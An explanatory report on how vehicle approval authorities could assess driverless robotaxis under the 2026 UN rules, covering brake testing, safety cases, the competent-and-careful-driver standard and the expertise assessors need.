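# How certification authorities can evaluate automated vehicles by common methods while keeping manufacturers' designs confidential

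## How vehicles are approved and why automated driving strains the system

Vehicle approval is the process by which a government checks that a car, truck or bus meets its safety rules. In most countries, the manufacturer submits a new model to a public authority before sale, and the authority grants or refuses a certificate after the model is tested. In the United States, the manufacturer first judges whether the vehicle complies, and the government checks afterwards. Both systems developed around mechanical parts and human drivers. When a vehicle drives itself, the regulator also has to judge the driving.

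The two arrangements are called type approval and self-certification, and both are defined in a treaty known as the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016). Under this treaty, countries write common vehicle rules, called UN Regulations, through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and accept one another's certificates. In type approval, a country's approval authority carries out the required checks and then declares that a type of vehicle, equipment or part conforms to a given Regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is identical to the approved product. In self-certification, the manufacturer vouches for its own products "without any preliminary administrative control", and the authorities may take random samples from the market to check whether they conform.

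Type approval involves three parties. The applicant is the manufacturer or its representative, and may apply for a given type in only one country. The approval authority is the public body that is responsible for every aspect of the approval and issues the certificate. It may designate a technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body, to test on its behalf. Some technical services test in their own facilities, while others supervise tests at the manufacturer's track. An authority can also act as its own technical service.

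### A brake, from application to certificate

Braking is a good example of the procedure because its rules are old, detailed and based almost entirely on measurement. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) covers passenger cars and light goods vehicles. Approval applies to a vehicle type "with regard to braking", so the technical service tests a whole car rather than a separate disc or caliper.

The manufacturer applies with a description of the type (its mass, axle loads, top speed, engine, gears and tyres), a list of the brake components, a diagram of the assembled system, and drawings detailed enough to locate and identify each component. It also supplies a representative car. Under the general rules of the 1958 Agreement, the authority must choose the version of the model likely to perform worst and record why, a practice known in the treaty as "worst-casing".

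For the basic test, the technical service loads the car to its maximum mass and takes it to a level road with good grip and little wind. The brakes start "cold", which here means between 65 and 100 °C. At 100 km/h, with the engine disconnected, the driver presses the pedal with a force of no more than 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram load. The car has to stop within a distance *s*, in metres, that depends on its speed *v* in km/h:

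*s* = 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*²

At 100 km/h the first term is 10 metres and the second is 60, so the car must stop within 70 metres. The first term is the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds, which allows for the time the brakes take to build up force. The second is the distance it needs to stop at a steady deceleration of 6.43 metres per second squared, which the Regulation also prescribes separately. The car must stay inside a lane 3.5 metres wide while it stops. The technical service repeats the test with the car unladen. It then heats the brakes by applying them fifteen times, once every 45 seconds, and measures again. The hot brakes must still deliver at least 60 per cent of their cold performance.

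If the car passes, the authority records the test speeds, measured performance and pedal forces on a standard form and assigns an approval number. The manufacturer then marks every car of that type with a circle around the letter E and the number of the country that granted the approval (11 for the United Kingdom, 4 for the Netherlands). Other countries applying the Regulation accept that approval without testing again. Before granting approval, the authority also checks that the factory has controls to keep building the same car, and it reviews those controls at least once every three years. A manufacturer that later changes the brakes must tell the authority, which decides whether new paperwork is enough or the car needs more tests or a new approval.

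eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, the US federal rule, also sets a maximum stopping distance of 70 metres from 100 km/h, and a car complies if at least one of its six stops falls within that distance. But in the United States, no authority issues a certificate before the car goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has its own test instructions for checking compliance, such as NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 135* (2005). Europe and the United States therefore require the same stopping distance but differ on who judges the brakes and when.

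### What a robotaxi company asks an authority to judge

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless taxi in one city centre. The cameras, radar, computers and software that do the driving make up its automated driving system, or ADS. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, an active ADS performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving. Tactical functions include choosing when to change lanes, and operational ones include turning the wheel. The passenger only picks the destination. Driver-assistance features, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, are not ADS because a human still has to watch the road and take part in the driving.

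No ADS drives everywhere. The company designs this one for mapped streets in the city centre, at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow or dense fog. Those limits are its operational design domain, or ODD. They limit what the company has to prove to an evaluator, but the company also has to prove that the robotaxi can detect fog closing in and stop safely before it is driving in conditions it wasn't designed for.

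Evaluators break driving into scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations. In one, a delivery van pulls into the robotaxi's lane 15 metres ahead and brakes. A tester can run this scenario in simulation, stage it on a closed track with a dummy van, or watch for it in real traffic.

The company gathers its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the robotaxi is safe enough for those streets. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones, for example that the system detects a pedestrian in dark clothing early enough to stop. The company supports each narrow claim with test results, simulations and analyses of what happens when a camera fails. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single pass-or-fail performance limit, such as the brake's 70 metres.

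A safety case describes a vehicle at one moment, so the company also needs a safety management system, the processes by which it finds, reduces and monitors risk for as long as the robotaxis are in service. They determine who reviews a near miss, who can block a software release, and how a complaint from the fire brigade reaches the engineers who can act on it.

### Where the brake method breaks down

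The brake test works because only a few properties of a brake matter and testers know from physics which conditions are hardest. A heavier car is harder to stop, and hot brakes grip less well than cold ones. If the car passes in the hard conditions, the technical service can safely assume that it would pass in easier ones.

Nothing similar is true of the robotaxi. Even the single scenario of the van cutting in has a million versions if six things can each take ten values: the speed of each vehicle, the gap between them, how hard the van brakes, the wetness of the road and the angle of the sun. Worst-casing depends on identifying the worst case in advance, but the hardest version may not look hard. A system that copes with a gap of 10 metres could fail at 15 because low sun on the van's white side interferes with a camera.

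Even the list of things a robotaxi might meet is open-ended. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, in May 2026, a month before governments voted on the new UN rules, the experts drafting them considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a July meeting.

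Software updates also strain type approval, which rests on the manufacturer's promise that each car it sells matches the one the authority approved. A robotaxi company can change overnight how its whole fleet drives. Under the 1958 Agreement, the authority can simply revise the documents if it considers a change unlikely to have "an appreciable adverse effect" on safety and the type still complies. An engineer can usually judge this for a new brake lining, but a retrained driving model may need much the same evidence as the original approval did, because retraining can alter behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested, in a presentation that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, that authorities examine the processes by which a company develops and changes its AI instead of re-approving each update of the model. This would save a great deal of repeated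 work, but the approval would depend more on the company's own procedures.

A technical service can measure a car's 70-metre stopping distance without knowing how the brakes work inside. But its tests of a robotaxi cover a tiny share of the situations the vehicle will meet. To assess the rest, it has to know why the system behaved as it did, what data the developers trained it on, and which failures they have already found. The company holds most of that knowledge, and some of it may not exist. The newest designs are "end-to-end", meaning that a single AI model handles the entire task from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. In another October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed concerns about such systems, including limited visibility into their decisions, behaviour that testers struggle to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

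The American brake standard shows how little of this the older rules cover. It requires a foot control, which, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, is an unworkable barrier for a vehicle built without pedals. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS will drive, and to keep the stopping distances. The change is sensible, but it does not address whether the ADS brakes when it should. A robotaxi could stop in 70 metres every time its brakes are applied and still fail to brake for a child. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the agency had yet to propose any substantive performance standards for the ADS itself. In July NHTSA began collecting comments for updated voluntary guidance on automated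 driving.

Brake rules began to change once electronics came between the pedal and the wheel. A footnote in Regulation No 13-H covers failures in the part of the system that carries the braking signal. Until authorities agree on uniform tests, the manufacturer gives the technical service its own analysis of what could fail, and the two discuss and agree on it. Another clause has the manufacturer outline in confidence how it protects a warning signal against tampering. These are small exceptions in brake approval, which otherwise relies on measurement, but arguments from the manufacturer's own analysis and confidential disclosure are central to approving an ADS.

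### Three demands on the authority

The authority that receives the robotaxi company's application has to judge the vehicle for itself, because a certificate that repeats the manufacturer's conclusion gives the public no new information. It also has to judge the vehicle as other authorities would. Its approval can open markets in countries that never examined the vehicle, and if authorities differ in strictness, manufacturers have a reason to apply to the most lenient. Finally, it has to keep the design secret, because these companies compete on their driving software and the data behind it, and a company that expects leaks will hand over as little as it can.

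These demands conflict. An authority that wants to form its own view of the robotaxi needs to examine the design in depth, and each additional person who examines it could disclose it. Authorities that want to reach the same answers need to compare their reasoning and the material behind it. The 1958 Agreement already entitles a country applying a Regulation to ask another for "all relevant information" behind a decision to grant or refuse an approval. For a brake, that information is a set of drawings and some stopping distances, but for a robotaxi it could include much of the safety case.

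A fixed public test used everywhere could make evaluations consistent and keep designs confidential, because any competent laboratory could run it without access to the design. But a company could tune its system to the published scenarios, and the authority would learn little about how the system handles other scenarios, which it was supposed to assess using its own judgement.

Secrecy also complicates dealings between companies, since the firm that builds the ADS may not build the car. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit, so that a supplier would go through the audit once and then sell to several carmakers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the difficulties they listed included the possible withholding of information and unclear legal responsibility.

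### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. At the June session, the forum also amended roughly 90 existing Regulations so that they also fit vehicles with an automated driving system, including those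 without a steering wheel or pedals.

There are two instruments because there are two treaties. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the instruments apply a common set of technical requirements through different legal routes.

No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement and leads to type approval with mutual recognition. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It is not yet in force. In June, governments voted to establish the draft, which under the treaty requires four-fifths of those present and voting. News reports called this adoption, but under the treaty adoption is a later step. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties in a notice dated 30 July. The Regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties register their disagreement within six months of that notification,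 by about 30 January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day. UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was much too early for No. 185.

When the Regulation enters into force, it will not bind countries that have registered their disagreement or notified the Secretary-General that they do not intend to apply it yet. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. The European Union acted before the UN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lays down type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, and the Commission has since amended them.

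GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, a parallel treaty that accommodates self-certifying countries such as the United States. Its parties adopt rules by consensus (European Commission, 2025). A GTR produces no internationally recognised certificate. Each party must write the text into its own law and may then enforce it through self-certification or a national type-approval system. American support for GTR No. 26 therefore does not bind an American robotaxi company until NHTSA writes its own rule.

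Governments expect to amend both texts at least twice, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to the drafting group's mandate as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. A separate workshop on putting the rules into practice, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026. Its task is to let authorities and industry compare how they interpret the two texts and to recommend changes where the interpretations differ.

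## What a unified assessment method contains

Authorities can share four parts of an assessment method: the requirements, the kinds of evidence, the tests and the pass marks. The brake rules in Regulation No. 13-H standardise all four, so a car that needs 71 metres to stop from 100 km/h fails in every country that applies them. Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 standardise about half as much.

| What authorities share | Brakes (Regulation No 13-H) | Automated driving (Regulation No. 185) |
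|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Yes, as measurable limits | Yes, but in general terms |
| Kinds of evidence | Yes: drawings and measurements | Yes: company processes, a safety case, test results, reports from the road |
| Tests | Yes, down to brake temperature and pedal force | No fixed procedures |
| Pass marks | Yes: 70 metres from 100 km/h | No numerical limits on driving performance |

The requirements share common wording but leave a lot open. Sidley quotes the January 2026 draft of the GTR, under which "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The firm found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The ADS must also obey traffic rules, which differ between countries and sometimes between cities, so the same requirement can mean different driving in Paris and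 Leeds.

### From the company's files to the road

Suppose the robotaxi company from the earlier example applies for approval under Regulation No. 185. The authority first audits the company's safety management system. The company supplies documents describing how it manages safety during development, production, deployment and service, and it must also arrange periodic internal and external audits. The documents include a safety policy. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service verifies that the policy covers the company's safety principles, the inherent risks of its ADS work, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety, and how it involves staff.

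An auditor could confirm most of that from documents alone. In July 2026 the experts drafting the guidance considered two changes that would make the check even less demanding. One would replace a sentence about developing competence through structured training with one about having and maintaining training plans, which a company could satisfy even if nobody followed its plan. The other would remove the word "effective" from a line about communication channels. There may be a good reason for both changes, since guidance is not supposed to add duties to those in the Regulation.

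Process audits are more useful when the software changes, because periodic certification cannot track the effects of updates, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out. If the authority has seen how the company tests a release, and has checked that it follows that process, it has some reason to trust the next one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous-vehicle developers in the United States, objects that regulating processes sets no floor for safety performance and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The first objection is correct, since a well-organised company can still build a car that fails to detect pedestrians, so the authority also needs evidence about the vehicle.

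That evidence is in the safety case. The company first describes the robotaxi's ODD, including the other road users it will meet there. The company then identifies hazards, explains what it has done about each, and argues that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

The company might claim that the robotaxi avoids a collision with the van that cuts in whenever a competent and careful driver would. It would argue that it knows the range of gaps and speeds at which vans cut in on those streets, and that its tests cover that range. Its evidence would be traffic recordings, simulation runs and track tests. The authority looks for weaknesses in the reasoning, and might ask whether the recordings include winter or whether any test combined a wet road with low sun. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit the manufacturer's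 scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. An authority that doubts a claim can ask for a demonstration, an audit or more tests.

Parts of a safety case can be assessed with a matrix of test cases. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one in which the assessor compares each result with a reference and marks it as a pass or a fail. This works for numerical requirements. For general requirements, which have no strict metric, the paper calls for a convincing argument supported by quantified evidence, and it notes that regulations do not specify how to evaluate such an argument. The requirements that Sidley quotes are general, so a reviewer under Regulation No. 185 will spend much of the time weighing arguments.

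The company must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. It supplies the results and reasons to believe them, including how well its simulator matches reality. The authority judges whether each test environment suits the claim it supports, and it can run confirmatory tests, which are spot checks on the company's results. If the company reports that its robotaxi stopped a metre short of the van in simulation, the technical service can restage a few of those runs on a track. A clear mismatch would cast doubt on the whole batch of simulations, while a match would support only runs similar to those restaged. Because the Regulation prescribes no fixed procedure, two authorities with the same file may choose different spot checks.

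After approval, the company must keep monitoring its fleet, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authority and use them to revise its list of hazards. The vehicle records safety-related data in a standard format, and the company must provide whatever the authority needs to interpret them. The authority can then compare the reports with the safety case. Suppose the company assumed in its safety case that a van would cut in at less than 10 metres once every 1,000 kilometres, but the fleet encounters this once every 100 kilometres. An assumption behind the approval would then be wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

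How much the authority learns depends on which events the company must report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises the draft's injury threshold, which depends on "medical attention" and could include somebody who seeks a bandage at a pharmacy. It also criticises the damage threshold, which depends on whether the vehicle needs a tow, because a light knock to a sensor can leave an automated vehicle undrivable. Some over-reporting seems acceptable in the first years of service, when nobody knows which minor events matter, though it gives authorities more to read.

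Crashes are rare, and crash data comes too late to prevent the harm it records, so regulators also want measures that give earlier warning. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each measure's score (the area under the curve) is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so random guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but the data came from human drivers. A robotaxi fleet also produces thousands of hours of normal driving for each crash, so even a measure this accurate would raise many false alarms.

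### Who the competent and careful driver is

Regulation No. 185 uses a human driver as the standard for judging all this evidence. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes its requirement that, as a general concept, the ADS be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk, and it can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a fleet could have fewer crashes overall than careful drivers do but hit more cyclists. Britain's draft safety principles address that case by requiring vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

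The careful driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Department cites research by the robotaxi operator Waymo, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025, as evidence that such vehicles do better than an average human driver. A margin that large makes it plausible that they also do better than a careful driver, but an authority shouldn't treat it as proof. The Department also mentions an operator that compares its system with a model of an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted, which is closer to the Regulation's standard.

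Nobody has settled how good the careful driver is. When an earlier British government proposed the standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher bar, and others doubted that automated vehicles could reach this one. In six workshops, members of the public often found the phrase ambiguous and described careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash rates. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

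Authorities have started to add detail to the definition themselves. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its framework for assessing driving examiners to automated vehicles, and they intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a method for automated lane-keeping systems that defines the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, a standard few ordinary motorists would meet.

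### One street, two correct verdicts

This invented example uses two approaches that the draft guidance permits. A robotaxi drives at the 40 km/h speed limit past a row of vans parked outside a school. A child could step out between the vans, so a careful human driver would slow to 30 km/h. The robotaxi stays at 40 km/h because it reacts faster. It would start braking 0.2 seconds after a child came into view, compared with 0.75 seconds for the human. Both vehicles would then slow at 7 metres per second squared.

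The stopping distance *d* depends on the speed *v* (in metres per second), the reaction time *t* and the deceleration *a*:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

This gives a stopping distance of 2.2 + 8.8 = 11.0 metres for the robotaxi and 6.2 + 5.0 = 11.2 metres for the human driver. If the child steps out 12 metres ahead, both stop in time. At 10 metres, both hit the child, the robotaxi at about 14 km/h and the human driver at about 15 km/h.

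Authority A compares what happens to the child with the robotaxi and with a reference driver, finds the robotaxi marginally safer and accepts the result. Authority B assesses behaviour, asking whether the vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts its speed to its surroundings, as the British draft principles require. It rejects the result because the vehicle passes a school without slowing down.

Both authorities have applied the standard correctly. The Regulation refers to a level of safety, which favours A. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that the guidance recognise both reference-driver and behaviour-based approaches, and a later version adds that no single approach is presumed better. B can also defend its verdict by pointing out that the calculation assumes the robotaxi detects every child within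 0.2 seconds, and that a lower speed would protect the child if detection took longer. A could answer that its review of the safety case tested that assumption, and that B is penalising a machine for lacking a habit that humans need because they react slowly.

Both authorities would also have to use the same reference driver. Suppose B picks a driver good enough for examiner training, who slows to 25 km/h outside the school. With the same reaction time and brakes, that driver stops in 8.7 metres. The robotaxi, which needs 11 metres, would then fail on outcomes as well. If the company had applied only to A, B's country would normally have had to accept A's approval anyway.

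The Department for Transport expects the two approaches to converge. It reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This prediction seems likely to hold across a whole fleet, but it gives an authority little help in assessing a single vehicle that behaves differently from such drivers yet stops just as soon.

Britain considered a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of the draft principles. One reason was the volume of evidence required. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in every 200 million miles. The chance of driving *n* million miles without a fatal crash is then *e*^(−*n*/200), which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 600. A fleet would therefore need to drive some 600 million miles without a fatal crash before an authority could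 be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than human drivers on this measure, and British pilots will be far too small for that. The Department also cited differences in risk between types of road, gaps in police collision data, and the fact that collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise the vehicle.

### Guidance, workshops and a list of mismatches

Governments know that authorities may interpret the rules differently. Their main remedy is a guidance and interpretation document for both instruments. A May 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains the requirements and gives examples without creating new obligations. It covers how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and approach confirmatory tests, and which events count as critical. At a July meeting in Brussels, the experts worked through nearly 60 requests for changes.

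The document should settle many smaller disagreements, such as what to put in a report, but not the dispute outside the school. Under the proposed wording, the manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking national circumstances into account, and may combine several approaches. An authority will at least be able to see which driver the company had in mind and challenge the choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for the World Forum to consider the text in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. If Regulation No. 185 enters into force at the end of January, the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final.

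In a paper dated 30 September 2026, the United Kingdom raised the more basic problem that the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 do not match the instructions for assessing them in section 8. Some requirements have no assessment provision, so each authority has to devise its own check. Section 8 also contains assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, which gives a manufacturer grounds to refuse what the authority asks for. Elsewhere, the two parts are worded differently or have no direct link. The United Kingdom asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, move its contents elsewhere or delete it.

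If governments delete section 8, authorities will share requirements but have fewer shared instructions for checking them. Aligning the section would take longer but bring the Regulation closer to a shared set of checks. Any amendment has to go through the second phase of drafting, whose first meeting is due in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

In the meantime, authorities can bring such problems to the workshop that began in October. It runs until November 2028 and is open to all World Forum participants. Its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing organisations, and OICA, the international association of car manufacturers. The first session was mostly about appointments, and participants were invited to send in questions. The workshop cannot overrule an authority. Its usefulness will depend on whether authorities bring it real cases, and the most instructive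 ones will probably involve material that a manufacturer considers secret.

### European, Chinese and American versions

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in March 2026, relies on much the same evidence as the UN rules. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, list a safety management system, criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results (especially those from simulation), and data that the manufacturer reports once vehicles are in use. The EU rule also sets traffic scenario parameters for both manufacturers and authorities to use, which brings it closer to common tests than Regulation No. 185. Two authorities can still disagree about a result, but they start from the same parameters, such as the range of gaps and speeds for a vehicle cutting in. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the UN Regulation into its own approval system.

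China's representative told the drafters' parent group in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation followed the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions" to suit the Chinese system, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The 1998 Agreement lets governments adopt stricter rules than the global ones. A manufacturer that satisfies the GTR may therefore have more to prove in China. In turn, a proposal for the UN guidance would confirm two Chinese standards among its references, one on what happens when components fail and one on hazards that arise when everything works as designed.

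The UN text is hardest to fit into United States law. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies. "Competent and careful" doesn't meet that requirement. In March 2026, Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country must notify the World Forum in writing, and give the reason, if it decides it cannot incorporate a GTR.

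American regulators would prefer tests of driving competence that any laboratory could repeat. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation hopes that a multi-year NHTSA research project on safety standards for automated vehicles will help produce them. NHTSA has also listed "behavioral competencies" (abilities such as yielding to a pedestrian) and advanced testing methods among the possible chapters of its new voluntary guidance, and will take comments on the guidance until 31 July 2027. These are still plans, and the Alliance notes that the draft GTR, which also uses the term "behavioral competency", does not specify how to assess one, what counts as a pass or which authority decides.

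### Fixed tests or judged arguments

An existing UN rule shows what a fixed test can look like. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out when a system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. Provided that the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (TTC), in seconds, satisfies

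TTC > *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35

*v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay before the brakes take full effect. If a car doing 50 km/h meets a van doing 30 km/h, the difference is 5.6 metres per second and the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. With a gap of 15 metres, the car has 2.7 seconds, so it must avoid hitting the van.

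Anyone can do that calculation. The manufacturer knows in advance whether it will pass, a second authority can repeat the test, and neither authority has to see the software. A Consumer Reports representative quoted by Collision Repair Mag wanted the same from the UN rules, arguing that any comparison with a careful driver needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". The Alliance made a similar request from the industry's side, complaining that the draft gives no benchmark for how much validation is sufficient, which leaves manufacturers with an open-ended duty to test.

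But the formula covers only vans that hold their speed, so somebody has to write another test for a van that brakes while changing lanes. Authorities could publish a range of gaps and speeds and draw the exact values at random on the day of the test, which would make it harder for companies to tune their software to the tests. They would still be testing only the kinds of situation that somebody had thought to include. A safety case makes the company responsible for identifying those situations. The company must explain why its list is long enough and what the vehicle does in a situation that isn't on it.

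Critics of safety cases worry that the verdict will depend on who reads the argument. A well-written case can hide a missing hazard, and a reviewer who has spent months with the company's engineers may come to see the vehicle as they do. The American statutory objection also remains, since a manufacturer cannot certify its own compliance with a standard whose meaning depends on a reviewer. Supporters can reply that a safety case need not be vague, because the company can commit to numerical limits before testing and the authority can check a sample of the results itself. This makes the argument easier to test, but the company still proposes the limits and the authority must decide whether they are strict enough.

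The AAMVA (2026) comments, from the association of American motor vehicle administrators, support the draft GTR for choosing performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The Alliance also wants performance-based rules, but complains that several provisions of the draft are not clear or objective enough. It concedes, however, that a measurable human benchmark is still being researched and that codifying one too early could add to the ambiguity. On that view, regulators cannot yet replace the careful-driver standard with a numerical one.

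Fixed tests are most useful as a minimum standard. A robotaxi that hits a steady van from 15 metres away should not be approved, however good its safety case is, and governments could agree on a few dozen such limits well before 2029. Those limits would give authorities common tests and pass marks for part of the driving task. For the rest, authorities would still have to judge a safety argument. In the example of the parked vans outside the school, the two authorities agreed on every measurement but disagreed about what a careful driver would do.

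## The staff an approval authority needs

An authority that judges safety arguments needs competent assessors, meaning people who can find the errors in a manufacturer's argument. Checking that the paperwork is complete is a separate and easier skill. It involves confirming that every claim has evidence attached, that test reports carry signatures and software version numbers, and that no required document is missing. This check is almost enough for brakes, because a full set of valid measurements either falls within the limits or doesn't, but a safety case can be complete and still be wrong.

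### A flawed claim in a complete file

Suppose the robotaxi company claims that its vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at night less than once in 1,000 encounters. The company ran 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure. The file contains a log of every run, a report comparing the simulator with track tests, and the signature of the engineer responsible.

A reviewer who checks for completeness finds everything in place and may even check the arithmetic. If the vehicle fails with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is

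(1 − *p*)^*n*

With 3,000 encounters, this chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, as it claimed.

A competent reviewer asks where the 3,000 encounters came from and learns that engineers recorded 30 real pedestrians and replayed each recording 100 times, with the robotaxi approaching at slightly different speeds. Speed matters a great deal for braking but has little effect on whether a camera can pick out a dark coat, so if the system detects a pedestrian in one replay, it will almost certainly detect the same pedestrian in the other 99. For detection, the company therefore has closer to 30 trials than 3,000. With *n* at 30, the formula gives a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

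The evidence supports a claim roughly a hundred times weaker than the one in the safety case, although nothing in the file was false and the robotaxi may be as good as the company believes. The reviewer might also ask whether the developers trained the detection model on any of the same 30 recordings. If they did, the test would reveal little about how the robotaxi handles pedestrians it has never seen.

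An authority should add both questions to a checklist so that less experienced staff can catch the same mistake next time. A checklist is less help with a mistake that nobody has made before, and it can't establish whether a company's answers are correct. A company that believes its runs are independent will tick the box, and somebody still has to judge whether they are.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains a similar trap. It covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The regulation lists basic test scenarios but leaves the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria, and the authority can demand extra scenarios. In one test, the technical service places the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the bottom of a ramp, and the car must stop before hitting it.

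The rule defines that object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what it is. A system that cannot detect a toddler sitting on the ground could therefore face a larger dummy in all eight positions and pass every time. But another clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, including toddlers. Following the test steps alone would not reveal that the system fails this requirement. A competent assessor would notice that the system's limits had determined the dummy's size, and would use the authority's powers to test with a smaller one.

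### Eight kinds of expertise

Few people could find every such error, because finding them all takes expertise from different professions. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* points out that AI modules need specialised evaluation of how they generalise to situations unlike their training data and how they handle rare cases. It adds that cybersecurity threats can affect both safety-critical and non-critical functions. The table lists the main skills needed to assess the robotaxi, with an invented example of what an authority could miss without each one.

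| Skill | Where the assessment needs it | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (hazards caused by faults) | Analysis of component failures | The main and backup computers share a power supply, so one fault stops both |
| Safety of the intended function (hazards that arise when nothing is broken) | List of hazards and limits of the ODD | A working camera loses sight of cyclists against a low sun |
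| Machine learning | Training data and model updates | An update improves detection of cars but worsens detection of wheelchairs |
| Simulation | Evidence that virtual tests match reality | The simulator gives the software the exact position of every object, so the runs never test the cameras |
| Statistics | Test results and reports from the road | The company counts 30 pedestrians as 3,000 encounters |
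| Human factors | Passengers, remote staff and other road users | One remote assistant receives calls from four stranded vehicles at once |
| Cybersecurity | Vehicle software and the company's network | An attacker enters through the entertainment system and reaches the brakes |
| Auditing | Safety management system | The company has a procedure for near misses but has not closed a case in six months |

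An authority that hired one specialist for each row would still miss some hazards that involve more than one field. Suppose the backup computer responds to a failure by stopping the robotaxi in its lane. The functional safety engineer tests and approves this. The human factors specialist, reading a different chapter, approves the message that tells passengers the trip is over. Neither considers that the vehicle might stop in a tunnel, where the passengers would read the message and climb out into traffic. At least one person has to read the whole argument and understand enough of each part to notice how they interact.

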